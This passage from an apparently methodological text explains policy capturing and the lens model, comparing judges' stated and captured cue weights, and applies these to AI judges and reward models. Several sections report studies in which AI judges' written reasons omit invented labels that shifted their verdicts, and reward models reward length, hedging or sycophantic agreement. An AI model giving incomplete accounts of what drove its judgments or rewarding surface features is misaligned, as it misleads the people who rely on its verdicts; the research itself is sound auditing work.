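The fitted weights were 1 for the initial guess, 1.64 for a weak cue and 5.21 for a strong one. A weak cue therefore has 38% of the total weight when paired with another weak cue, but 21% when paired with a strong one. Averaging also means that adding a favourable cue can lower a judgement. By Birnbaum's fitted values, a student who saw only the strong cue at its highest level would predict 24.5. Adding a weak cue at a moderately high level would lower the prediction to 24.1, although the correct prediction rises from 24 to 25.

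A nurse may weight respiration rate differently when only two vital signs are available than when a chart shows five. Most policy-capturing studies can't detect this because they show the same cues in every case.

### Cases and search records that can separate the models

Hogarth and Karelaia say that judges can be modelled "as if" they multiplied and added in their heads, because a weighted sum summarises the results of many different processes. Defenders of regression don't usually claim that judges actually do this arithmetic, and Hogarth and Karelaia note that people find it difficult to weight more than about three cues and tend to simplify.

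Such a summary can still be useful for prediction. In Rorer's simulation, added noise reduced the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same applicants to 0.60. For nine of the 11 rules, a weighted sum fitted to the first set predicted the second set better than the first set itself did, although most of the rules weren't weighted sums. But because both sets covered the same applicants, this doesn't show that the weights would predict verdicts on a different mix.

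To learn which rule a judge follows, a researcher needs cases on which the rules disagree. For the admissions rule above, the researcher could compare an applicant who scores 3 on the test and 0 on every other cue with one who scores 3 on every cue. The regression predicts ratings of 1.2 and 2.6, but the rule admits both. If the judge stops at the first cue when it is decisive, changing the later cues should make no difference.

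Few ordinary cases help to tell models apart. Hogarth and Karelaia found that sensible models disagree on 8% to 30% of cases. *Simply criminal* (Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh, 2011) compared the matching heuristic with a weighted sum by asking 40 burglars to judge from photographs whether houses were occupied. Each burglar saw 20 randomly selected photographs. If the two models disagreed as often as in Hogarth and Karelaia's calculations, only about two to six photographs per burglar would help to separate them.

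Laboratory researchers can choose cases that distinguish between models. Leiser and Schatzberg describe experiments in which people learn a task with feedback and then judge new cases on which take-the-best and a rival model make different predictions. In one experiment, by Lee and Cummins, some people's choices fitted take-the-best and others' fitted a rule that uses all the cues. Pooling their choices would have hidden this difference. Dhami and Belton also raise this problem for research on courts in *On getting inside the judge's mind*.

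Researchers can also record which cues people look at, and in what order, by making them ask for each one. Hogarth and Karelaia report that people often keep looking after take-the-best would have stopped. This is good evidence that they don't follow its stopping rule, but weaker evidence that the extra cues affect their choices, since they may only want reassurance. The results may also not apply to judges who can see all the cues at once. Bröder and Newell, in a review that Leiser and Schatzberg cite, argue that the main difficulty in using many cues is finding them, and that combining them takes less effort than researchers had assumed.

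### Three senses of "using" a cue

Saying that a judge uses a cue can mean three things. *Predictive use* means that knowing the cue helps predict the judge's verdicts on cases like those in the study. *Counterfactual use* means that the verdict on a case would be different if only the cue were different. *Mechanistic use* means that the process that produces the verdict takes in the cue and does something with it.

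The bail decisions show how predictive and counterfactual use can differ. The prosecution's request helped predict what the courts did. "Passing the buck" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the same defendant would have been more likely to get bail if the prosecution hadn't objected. The judges and prosecutors might instead have been reacting separately to the same facts. Dhami found that the earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case, which makes this explanation less likely. But those decisions could still have depended on something nobody recorded.

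A judge can also read a cue even when changing that cue alone would not change the verdict. Another of Rorer's simulated committees rated each applicant by their lowest score. If an applicant has zeros for both the test and the grades, raising the test score alone leaves the rating at zero, although the committee had to read the test score to apply its rule. Two judges can also respond identically to every possible change in the cues but calculate their verdicts differently, as with Hoffman's two formulas.

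A regression directly supports claims of predictive use, at least for cases with a similar mix of cues. It also supports claims of counterfactual use if the researcher varied the cues independently, or if the regression includes everything relevant that varies with them. Even then, a cue's weight is an average over cases and may be wrong for a particular applicant or defendant. Changing a cue in an actual case tests counterfactual use more directly. Claims of mechanistic use require evidence about the process itself, such as search records for people or internal states for AI models.

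## Asking judges which cues they use

Asking a judge which cues matter takes a few minutes, whereas policy capturing needs dozens of verdicts. The answers are *stated weights*, the importance a judge says it gives each cue. Researchers compare them with captured weights to measure *self-insight*, how well a judge knows its own policy. They now do the same with language models, which can produce explanations for their verdicts whether or not those explanations are accurate.

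### Ways of asking and comparing

Researchers often ask the judge to divide 100 points among the cues in proportion to their importance. Judges can also rank the cues or rate each one separately, for example from 0 to 100. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, tried more elaborate methods. In one, the least important cue gets a weight of 10, and the judge says how many times more important each of the others is. In another, called *pricing out*, the judge names the sum of money worth as much as a standard change in each cue. A researcher can also read a judge's written reasons and note which cues they mention, though this gives no numbers.

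A researcher can compare stated and captured weights by correlating the two lists, or by putting the stated weights into a formula and seeing how well it predicts the judge's verdicts. The two methods can give very different results because formulas with different weights often make similar predictions, an effect known as the flat maximum. If a judge states weights of 3:2:1 and the captured weights are 1:2:3, the lists correlate −1, but the formula with the stated weights would still reproduce many of the verdicts.

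### Do people overstate minor cues?

In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early research and concluded that stated weights were usually inaccurate. Judges seemed to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. John and Edwards complained that influential papers were still citing this view in the late 1970s, although newer studies had not confirmed it.

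The finding depends partly on how researchers measure importance. Slovic's two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies, and then each divided 100 points among the 11 factors. Slovic compared the points with two measures of each factor's importance. One was how far the average rating moved on a nine-point scale when the factor changed from bad to good. The other was the share of the variance in the ratings that the factor explained, which depends on the square of that movement.

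For the first broker, better near-term prospects raised the average rating by 2.17 points, and better performance in the past year raised it by 0.43. Prospects were five times as important as past performance by the first measure, but about 26 times as important by the second. A broker who gave prospects five times as many points as past performance would seem to have excellent insight by the first measure, but would seem to badly overstate the importance of past performance by the second.

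The first broker's points were very close to the measure of movement, and the second broker's were less close. Neither broker's points matched the shares of variance. Slovic thought this made movement the better measure, since experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. That argument is circular if the aim is to test their insight. But another reason to prefer movement is that people who call a factor important probably mean that it changes their verdict a lot.

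A regression can also miss cues that matter only in combination. The first broker had chosen the 11 factors as the minimum he needed. Five of them had no significant effect on their own, but four of those five had significant effects in combination with other factors. For example, he preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Some of these results may be due to chance, because Slovic found five significant pairs among the 55 possible, and about three would be expected by chance alone. Even so, a plain weighted sum would have made the broker's account of which factors he needed look less accurate than it was.

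Correlated cues cause a similar problem. John and Edwards describe an experiment by Schmitt in which students learned to predict an outcome from several correlated cues. In the version with four cues, the best regression weights were 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40, but every cue's correlation with the outcome was between 0.42 and 0.53. The students' stated weights were nearly equal, so they greatly overstated the minor cues relative to the regression weights but roughly matched the correlations.

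### Diamonds with known prices

John and Edwards knew the right weights because they taught people the policy themselves. Nine students estimated the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and saw the true price after each estimate. The computer set the price at 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500, plus a little random error. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with one another.

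A formula using the students' stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with one using the true weights. Captured weights did slightly better, at 0.97, while equal weights would have reached only 0.76. Most of the students therefore knew roughly which weights they had learned.

The other three students gave weights that did not fit their own estimates. All three ranked cut first, although they had apparently learned to price the diamonds mainly by carat. John and Edwards suggest that they may have been repeating a common belief about real diamonds. This is good evidence that a person can use one policy and describe another, but nine students are too few to show how common this is.

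A second experiment used eight students and correlated cues. Ranking, ratios, pricing out and trade-offs between cues all gave similar results, but the regression was less dependable. In one version, colour and clarity correlated 0.86, and a regression on the true prices gave clarity a negative weight even though the formula gave it a positive one. Judged against that regression, a student who correctly said that clarity raised the price would have seemed mistaken.

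### Recognising one's own policy

People may know their policy without being able to put numbers on it. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore tested whether people could recognize their own captured policy among other people's, and found that they could. This suggests that stated weights can understate self-insight. But recognition is an easier test, because someone could pass it knowing only that they give one cue unusually heavy weight. Performance also depends on how much the judges' policies differ, since even a judge with perfect insight couldn't pick out their own if all the policies were nearly the same.

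The results for doctors were less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British GPs tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones captured from their decisions. If the stated policies had been accurate and the captured ones wrong, the GPs should have recognised the stated ones more easily.

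*Justice judgments* also found limited self-insight. 49 employees rated the fairness of 56 real performance appraisals from their own organisation. They judged similar cases quite consistently, so erratic judging is unlikely to explain the mismatch between their stated and captured weights. The features of real appraisals are probably correlated, which makes captured weights less precise and might explain some of the mismatch.

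High agreement between the cues judges say they use and the cues they actually use would not prove self-insight. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what ought to have influenced them. Someone who says they prefer larger flats will usually be right, but a stranger could have guessed the same thing. A better test needs a judge whose preferences nobody could guess.

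### Models with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such judges by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices for each decision-maker but not the weights.

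Each trained model then made 50 new choices per decision-maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to capture its weights. The captured weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to consider a choice and report its weights without choosing, so it couldn't work out the weights from its earlier choices. The table shows the correlations between stated and captured weights.

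| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Control: statements from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the control, the untrained models answered the same questions about weights, and the researchers compared their answers with the trained models' captured weights. The untrained models' answers were not accurate, so common sense could not have produced the trained models' accurate reports. Those reports must have depended on something the models acquired in training.

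For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the improvement isn't just memorised answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation in research on people is about 0.80.

These correlations may be weaker evidence than they seem that the models report the sizes of the weights accurately. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that correctly reported only whether each weight was positive or negative would score 0.87. If it got the direction right 81% of the time, it would score 0.54. On the other hand, 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights, and errors in the captured weights lower the correlation even if the reports are perfect.

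Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models on choices may also have taught them to report the matching weights, without any process that examines how they choose.

The last two rows come from 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had no special training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports, and the researchers describe no control for this. The rise to about 0.70 shows that training made the reports more accurate, but the training may only have taught the models to express ordinary guesses as weights. Asking a different model to predict the weights would be a useful control.

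The experiments provide little evidence about today's much stronger models, or about tasks other than choosing between options with listed attributes. Stated and captured weights can also differ when language models make credit decisions.

### Reasons that leave out a label

AI judges usually give a written reason instead of a list of weights. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether these reasons mention a cue that changes the verdict. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

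GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. Gemini also chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% when those labels were reversed. Both judges' written reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

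At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 factual verdicts must have depended on the dates. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these percentages. Relying on the date can be reasonable, since a 1950 explanation of a scientific question may well be obsolete, but in that case the date would have been a good reason to give.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The next table shows the date-label results for five of the judges. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text.

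| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Reasons mentioning date | Stories: shift | Reasons mentioning date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. (GPT-4o's shifts are the same as in the earlier paper, so they are not an independent replication.)

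On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the author's education in 58% of its reasons and Qwen in 76%. Both also mentioned the date often on factual questions but almost never on stories, although their shifts were nearly as large on stories. A judge that mentions a cue in one task may therefore leave it out in another.

A model can also mention a cue that seems to make no difference. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and −3 points. The labels may still have had an effect, since opposite changes could have cancelled out. But the results show that counting mentions is a poor way to find out which cues move a judge's verdicts. Whether a model can correctly identify a cue it does not use needs a separate test.

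The judges were asked to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, considering correctness and clarity, not to list everything that influenced the verdict. Their omissions therefore show that the reasons they ordinarily give are incomplete, but not that they would have denied using the labels if asked. Plunkett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what models can report when asked and what they mention unprompted.

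### What people say they want from AI

Reward models learn from people's preferences, so it matters whether people can say what they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality, safety and creativity, were to them. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The researchers measured 12 features of each text and compared responses to the same prompt.

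The strongest predictor was length, which the survey hadn't asked about. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also chose one text feature to represent each surveyed attribute. People who gave an attribute a higher priority rewarded the matching feature by only 0.09 points more on average, with a standard error of 0.08.

Many of the stand-ins were bad, so that result is weak evidence of poor self-insight. The measure for factual, informative responses counted numbers and capitalised words. Someone can value facts without preferring responses that contain more of these, and the count had almost no relation to whether people found a response factual. Phrases expressing caution had no clear relation to perceived safety.

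Chen and colleagues then replaced the stand-ins with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each response. People who gave an attribute a higher priority did favour models that others considered strong on it, by an average of 0.93 points. Pairing priorities with the wrong attributes removed the effect. This is only moderate evidence of real but limited self-insight, because the opinions described whole models rather than individual responses, and models that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others.

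More concrete statements were better indicators of how much weight people gave length. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. But stated priorities didn't improve predictions of which responses people would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding the most helpful kind of personal information raised that by only 0.13 percentage points.

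When people explained particular choices, their explanations matched their impressions of the response much more closely than its measured features. Someone may choose a response because it seems informative without noticing that its length made it seem so. Their explanation is then accurate about the impression but omits the cue that produced it.

### When the report is wrong and when the regression is

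Chen and colleagues list three reasons why stated and captured weights may differ: the judge lacks insight, the judge is inconsistent, or the researcher has measured the wrong cues. Only a lack of insight is a fault in the judge's self-report.

To check for inconsistency and estimation error, a researcher can capture the weights twice from separate sets of verdicts. If the two sets of weights correlate only 0.50, even perfectly accurate stated weights would correlate about 0.71 with either set. In the study by Chen and colleagues, weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated just 0.02 on average. A mismatch between one participant's stated and captured weights would therefore be almost no evidence that the stated weights were wrong. The study's main comparisons are more trustworthy because they pool many participants.

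A mismatch is also weak evidence against the judge's report if the cues are strongly correlated, if the judge combines them in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, or if the survey and the regression define them differently. Most of these problems disappear when the researcher assigns a cue, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with the date labels. The texts were identical in both conditions, so an explanation that attributes a changed verdict only to the text's clarity must be incomplete.

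For ordinary cases, the best check is to use the stated and captured weights to predict verdicts that weren't used to estimate either set. If the captured weights predict well and the stated ones badly, the judge's report is probably wrong. If both predict well, the difference between them has little effect on those cases, though it could matter when cues conflict. If both predict badly, the judge may be inconsistent or may follow a rule that neither set describes.

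When a judge's stated weights agree with the weights estimated from its judgments, the researcher should still ask an outsider to guess the judge's weights. The judge has shown self-knowledge only if its stated weights are more accurate than the outsider's guesses.

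## Regressing the verdicts of AI judges and reward models on named cues

An AI judge can give ten thousand verdicts in an afternoon, so a researcher auditing one can avoid the small samples that weakened the studies of doctors and nurses. The lens model applies almost unchanged. The hard decisions are which responses to include, how to code the cues, and what to count as the truth.

### The audit, step by step

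The researcher starts with a pool of prompts and several responses to each, ideally drawn from the work the judge will grade. Responses should be compared only with others to the same prompt, because some prompts get high scores whatever the response. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that reward models' mean scores correlated across prompts with mean human ratings at only 0.08 to 0.24 on a set of Reddit posts, and at 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, a collection of rated AI responses. Subtracting each prompt's average score, or using pairs of responses to the same prompt, removes the differences between prompts.

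Next, the researcher codes the cues. A program can count words or headings, but cues such as truthfulness usually need a language model to code them. *SEAL* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo code 19 yes-or-no features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 were "spoiler" features that a reward model might have learned to reward by accident. *SEAL* then regressed the reward model's scores on these features to estimate how many points each one adds when the others stay the same.

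Coding errors can make a judge appear to use a cue it ignores. The noisy judge from the worked example rewards correctness and ignores length. If the coded values for correctness correlate 0.84 with actual correctness, the regression will still give length a weight of about 0.09, because length partly predicts the correctness that the coder missed. The researcher should check a sample of the codes by hand, and should not let the judge code its own cues without a comparison.

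The researcher then records the judge's scores or choices. For choices, the researcher shows each pair in both orders and, if the judge is a language model, also repeats some cases to measure random error. Finally, the researcher picks a criterion and fits two regressions on the same cues and cases, one to the criterion and one to the verdicts, then compares the weights, G, R_e, R_s and C. Many recent audits shrink the weights, so the lens model equation holds only approximately for them.

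A short list of cues often explains less of a reward model's scores than expected. In *Poolwise*, five human ratings of each response explained 31% to 42% of the variance in scores within prompts (an R_s of about 0.56 to 0.65). Models that used text features and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) explained 7% to 35% of the variance on new prompts. By contrast, five bars on a chart explained 78% of the variance in the Irish GPs' severity ratings. Since reward models make no random errors, the variance left unexplained in their scores must come from missing cues, nonlinear rules or errors in the ratings.

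### Choosing the criterion

The same judge can look good or bad depending on the criterion. Suppose the people who vote on the answers in the worked example also like length, with weights of 0.5 on correctness and 0.4 on length. The judge that likes length then has a G of 0.98 and an achievement of 0.62 against their votes, compared with 0.76 and 0.45 against true quality.

Real labels differ at least as much. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that labels favoured the more verbose of two responses 79% of the time in Nectar, which has AI-generated labels, and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. The two data sets also contain different kinds of pairs, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. But an audit would still have found verbosity a highly valid cue if it used only Nectar, and the opposite if it used only PPE Best-of-K.

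Checkable correctness, such as whether code passes its tests, is the firmest criterion, but it is available only for some tasks and doesn't cover qualities such as clarity. A later outcome, such as whether a patient recovered after medical advice, may be closer to what people care about. But outcomes take time and are usually known only for the response that somebody acted on, as with loans. Most audits therefore use human preference labels.

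### Preference labels have cue weights too

A preference label is a judgement, so a researcher can capture the labellers' policy in the same way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs of responses from a data set published by the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

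The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. As with models of human judges, similar accuracy doesn't show that the preference model relied on those 23 features. No feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also helped. The researchers coded stated and implied beliefs separately but reported only their combined effect, because the regression couldn't reliably separate the two.

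That regression has one weight for agreeing with the user, whether the user is right or wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For each data set, they took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
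|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the data set that Sharma and colleagues used, labellers favoured agreement more when the user had the facts right than when the user's moral claim was invalid. Part of the earlier result may therefore reflect people rewarding deserved agreement. Real users voting in Chatbot Arena showed the reverse pattern, favouring agreement more when the moral claim was invalid, which is more worrying. Unlike the earlier regression, these comparisons don't control for other qualities of the responses, so an agreeable response may have won because it was also clearer or longer.

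Such overlaps can be large. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 127,092 votes from a French site where people compare two models' answers. The estimated effect of formatting was +20.4% when the regression included only formatting cues, but +11.0% when it also included length and features of the language. Adding these cues raised the share of votes predicted correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%, another example of the flat maximum.

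Reward models can learn to give weight to a new cue from accidental patterns in their training labels. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred responses in one training set happened to be longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. After a reward model was trained on this set, the correlation between its preferences and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Its preferences had already correlated 0.34 with differences in length before this training.

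Judges can also weight a cue in the same direction as people but more heavily. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human choices between research answers with those of three language models and a reward model called Skywork. All four AI judges favoured answers with more diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, a stronger preference than people showed. They could not look up the cited work, so they were rewarding the appearance of wide reading.

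### Ten models and a human-rights court

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used the lens model to compare language models with organisations. The first was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of its rulings on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Half of the rulings had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded 45 yes-or-no cues in each case, such as those concerning delay and access to a lawyer. Ten language models then received the case profiles and decided whether there had been a violation. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the court's rulings and another to each model's, then compared each model's cue weights with the court's.

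The *cosine* between a model's cue weights and the court's is 1 when the two lists of weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exact opposites. It ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would weight the cues as the court did.

Telling the models which cues the court treats as strong, moderate or weak helped most of those that had started far from the court's policy. The cosine rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In another condition, the researchers told each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 about as much, but the cosine for Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.84, fell by 0.35.

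Across the ten models and three conditions, the cosine correlated 0.85 with accuracy, the share of rulings on which the model agreed with the court. Some correlation is inevitable because both numbers come from the same verdicts, and a model that matched every ruling would score 1 on both. The 30 data points also come from only ten models. Still, on this task, accuracy is a reasonable guide to whether a model weights these cues as the court does.

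The court's weights only partly describe its decisions. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression ranked the two correctly 71% of the time. The weights also contain sampling error, because all 45 were estimated from only 1,000 cases. This error would limit even a model with exactly the court's policy to a cosine of about 0.85 to 0.9, by a rough calculation that treats the cues as uncorrelated. The best models may therefore have been about as close to the court as this method could show.

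### Cosine and matching

The cosine equals G when the cues are uncorrelated and equally variable, but it leaves out correlations between them. In the worked example, the weights of the judge that rewards length have a cosine of 0.55 with the criterion's weights, but G is 0.76, because rewarding length also rewards correctness when the two are correlated.

The gap can be much wider. If one judge rewards the number of words and another the number of characters, the cosine between their weights is 0, but they would rank almost any set of answers the same way and G would be close to 1. The cosine can also overstate agreement. If two judges weight correctness and length 2:1 and 1:2, the cosine is 0.80 for any pool of answers, but G falls to 0.50 when the cues correlate at −0.5.

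The cosine is a better measure of whether two judges follow the same rule, since it doesn't change with the correlations among cues, while G better measures how closely their predicted verdicts will agree on a particular pool. But the cosine needs well-estimated weights, and when many cues overlap, a regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. A low cosine with a high G may mean this has happened. Weller and Barkett don't report G, so for the court we can't tell how much of the spread among models comes from overlapping cues.

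### A bank's policy that the models did not adopt

The second organisation was a German bank, represented by a well-known data set of 1,000 loan applicants, each with 20 cues and a label of "good" or "bad" credit risk. Weller and Barkett tested five models and analysed a balanced subset of 600 applicants, on which guessing would be right half the time. A regression fitted to the labels classified 71.5% of them correctly.

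| Model | Cosine with the bank | Cosine after hearing its policy | Accuracy at first | Rated "good" at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 52.5% | 5.5% |

The models were consistent. Given one applicant that a model had rated good and one it had rated bad, a regression on the cues ranked the good-rated applicant higher at least 90% of the time. Like Einhorn's pathologists, the models seem to have followed a policy almost unrelated to the criterion. Their low accuracy also doesn't show how much their policies differed. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate, but one approved 9% of applicants and the other 68%.

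Three of the cues are legally sensitive: age, being a foreign worker, and a combined category for sex and marital status. Weller and Barkett focused on the last two and measured reliance on each cue by its share of the total weight. The bank's shares were 0.13 for foreign-worker status and 0.16 for sex and marital status, similar to its share for housing. The models' averages were lower, at 0.11 and 0.08. When Weller and Barkett gave the models the bank's policy, the average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for the state of the applicant's bank account and from 0.06 to 0.18 for the length of the loan. But the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, and the average share for sex and marital status stayed about the same.

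Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted weights that they had learned were discriminatory. But they can't rule out that the models were simply bad at adopting this bank's policy, since all five performed near chance. Raw weights would also be better evidence than shares, because if a model starts to rely much more on the bank account, every other cue's share falls, even if the model still penalises foreign workers exactly as before.

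The labels also may not show the bank's policy. Weller and Barkett treat them as past decisions, but other users of the data set often take them to record whether the borrower repaid. If the labels record repayment, the fitted weights are cue validities among people who received loans. A weight on foreign-worker status would then describe how that status relates to repayment in that group, and would not be evidence that a loan officer discriminated.

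The models also labelled how important each cue was in each case. Claude Haiku rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, which Weller and Barkett contrast with the small weights in the regressions. The mismatch is clear after Claude heard the bank's policy, when its share for this cue was 0.03. Before that, the share was 0.15, higher than the bank's, so a statement that the cue mattered would have been fairly accurate.

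Weller and Barkett acknowledge that the cosine covers only weighted sums of the cues they coded, and that two organisations can't show which result is typical. They suggest that the models did better with the court because its standards are public and stable. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in their cues, difficulty and kind of label.

### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

Two judges may choose different winners because they detect different qualities in the responses or because they weight the same qualities differently. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sets and asked 21 AI judges to pick the better response in each pair. In separate queries, they asked the judges which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy and factual accuracy. The researchers asked every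 attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, which Cao and colleagues call a "hidden consensus". This figure excludes two small models that usually picked whichever response came second. With all 21 judges, it is 83.6%.

The consensus depends heavily on the filter. When two judges disagreed about the winner, only 22% of the attribute comparisons had a stable answer from both. Without the second query, agreement falls from 85.9% to 69.5%. The judges' overall choices were not filtered this way, so the comparison makes agreement on the attributes look better than it should. Agreement was also weakest on some of the attributes that ought to matter most. Judges who chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which response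 was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate, so many disagreements about the winner may still be disagreements about the facts.

There is better evidence that the judges also weight the attributes differently. For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression of its choices on its own attribute judgements. Each judge's weights agreed closely between two halves of the data (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but the weights of different judges correlated only 0.61 on average. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94.

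A judge might call a response clear because it already prefers that response, which would distort weights based on its own attribute judgements. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the majority's attribute judgements for every judge. The weights of different judges still correlated at only 0.58, and the regressions predicted the choices as well as before, with 82% accuracy.

Individual weights are easy to misread. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, but the regression divided the weight for correctness among 11 related attributes, including factual accuracy and logical validity. Differences between judges' weights may also have little effect on ordinary pairs. When Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's choices using Qwen3.5-27B's weights instead of the judge's own, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%.

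The researchers then kept the judges' attribute judgements but replaced their weights with ones fitted to the labels in each data set. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one of the data sets, the gain was 4.0 percentage points instead of 5.5. Fitted weights had also made the pathologists' coding of their slides useful. With only 256 labels from each data set, the method did better than fine-tuning (further training of the judge itself) on all four judges tested, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of them.

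Reweighting has two drawbacks. Asking a judge all 87 questions in both orders takes 174 queries per pair, although six attributes gave most of the benefit in the judges tested. The quality of the new weights also depends on the labels. Fitting them to Nectar would teach a judge to favour verbose responses, and fitting them to PPE Best-of-K to avoid them.

### Training against the scores changes the validities

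Training another model on a judge's scores changes the responses that the judge has to grade, and so does simply selecting the responses it scores highest. Suppose the judge that rewards length picks the answer it scores highest out of 16 for each question. If everything is normally distributed, the selected answers will be 1.13 standard deviations more correct than the average answer and 1.34 standard deviations longer. Their quality will be 0.79 standard deviations higher, so the selection helps.

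But among the winners, the correlation between length and correctness falls from 0.4 to about 0.09, because a winner that isn't long has usually won by being correct. The same effect made grades and interviews negatively correlated among admitted students. The judge's achievement also falls, from 0.45 among all the answers to 0.26 among the winners. A model that learns to imitate the winners will start the next round with answers whose length is only weakly related to their correctness. Training can also go further than selection, because the model can learn to write kinds of long, wrong answers that were rare in the original pool.

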